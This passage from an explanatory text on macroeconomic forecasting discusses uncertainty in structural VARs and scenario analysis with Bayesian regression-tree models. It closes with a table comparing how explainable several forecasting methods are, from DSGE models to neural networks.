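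Structural VARs also rest on uncertain choices. In *What Drives the Recent Surge in Inflation?*, Bergholt, Canova and colleagues (2025) call these models' shock decompositions "whimsical" because estimates of the baseline are so imprecise. If inflation is 8% and the baseline is 2%, shocks explain 6 points, but with a baseline of 4% they explain only 4. Bergholt and colleagues greatly reduce this uncertainty with a prior on the VAR's coefficients, which is another assumption. An economist can at least examine such assumptions and change them one at a time, which is much harder with a neural network's weights.

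### Scenarios with Bayesian tree models

Some structural tools also work with flexible models. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer (2025), in *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models*, replace each linear equation of a VAR with a sum of 250 small regression trees. They use about 25 quarterly US series starting in 1976. The model can produce conditional forecasts and estimate responses to shocks, but it requires simulation to compute them, whereas a linear VAR has formulas.

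Suppose a tree predicts growth of 2% after a quarter of positive growth and −4% after a quarter of negative growth. Next quarter's growth is normally distributed with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A forecaster who ignores the uncertainty would predict 2% for the following quarter. But there is a 16% chance that growth will be negative next quarter, so expected growth in the following quarter is 0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 4, or about 1%. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer therefore simulate many possible paths and average over them.

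One application estimated the model on data up to the end of 2017, then imposed three levels of financial stress on the first quarter of 2018. It measured the risk to growth by the 5th percentile of the forecasts, the value that growth has a 5% chance of falling below.

| Financial stress index | Description | 5th percentile of GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderate | About −5% |
| 3 | Similar to the 2008 crisis | About −10% |
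| 6 | Extreme | About −20% |

More stress raised the risk of a deep contraction but hardly moved the upper end of the forecasts. This asymmetry is not clear evidence of a nonlinear relationship. In the quarter when Pfarrhofer and Stelzer impose the stress, the model transmits it to output linearly, through the correlations of its errors. Uncertainty about those correlations also widens the forecasts as the imposed stress grows. The trees affect how the stress spreads only from the next quarter.

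The scenario also doesn't show why the stress index rises, because many combinations of shocks could raise it. In another application, Pfarrhofer and Stelzer isolate a financial shock by assuming that slow-moving series such as output and prices can't respond to it within the quarter. A large harmful shock affected payroll employment almost twice as much as an equally large favourable one, but the difference was not significant for shocks a third as large. A linear VAR would have forced the two effects to be equal in size and opposite in sign.

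This brings a flexible model closer to a structural explanation, but identifying the shock still depends on an assumed ordering, as in an ordinary structural VAR. The results can also depend on how the model treats extreme quarters. In a severe recession scenario based on the Federal Reserve's 2024 stress test, employment fell by about 6% in a version with constant volatility, but half as much in a version that could treat unusual quarters as noise. The Lucas critique applies to both versions because their trees are fitted to behaviour under past policies.

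### What stays explainable in each case

The table compares the six cases with a DSGE model used alone. The last column shows whether the method can estimate the effect of a policy change, not whether the estimate is right.

| Case | Level of the forecast | Revision of the forecast | Response to policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE model alone | Baseline and named shocks | Named shocks | Yes, if the theory holds |
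| Pellegrino: trees trained on an estimated cycle | Similar past months | New estimate of the cycle, which the Kalman filter can trace to individual indicators | No |
| Carriero and colleagues: BVAR with predicted residuals | Past data for the BVAR's part; no economic explanation for the correction | Same as for the level | No |
| Chib and colleagues: transformer trained on DSGE simulations | Recent inputs, but no named shocks | Changes in those inputs | No |
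| Drautzburg: DSGE model with an outside forecast | Baseline and named shocks, but not the outside forecaster's reasons | Named shocks, in proportions set by the DSGE model | Yes, from the DSGE model alone |
| Montes-Galdón: neural networks inside a trend model | Groups of indicators, with shares that depend on the network's design | Changes in the indicators and in the re-estimated weights | No |
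| Czech central bank: nowcasts passed to g3+ by economists | Named shocks, some of them chosen by economists | New data, outside assumptions and judgement | Yes, from g3+, though the Board can disagree |
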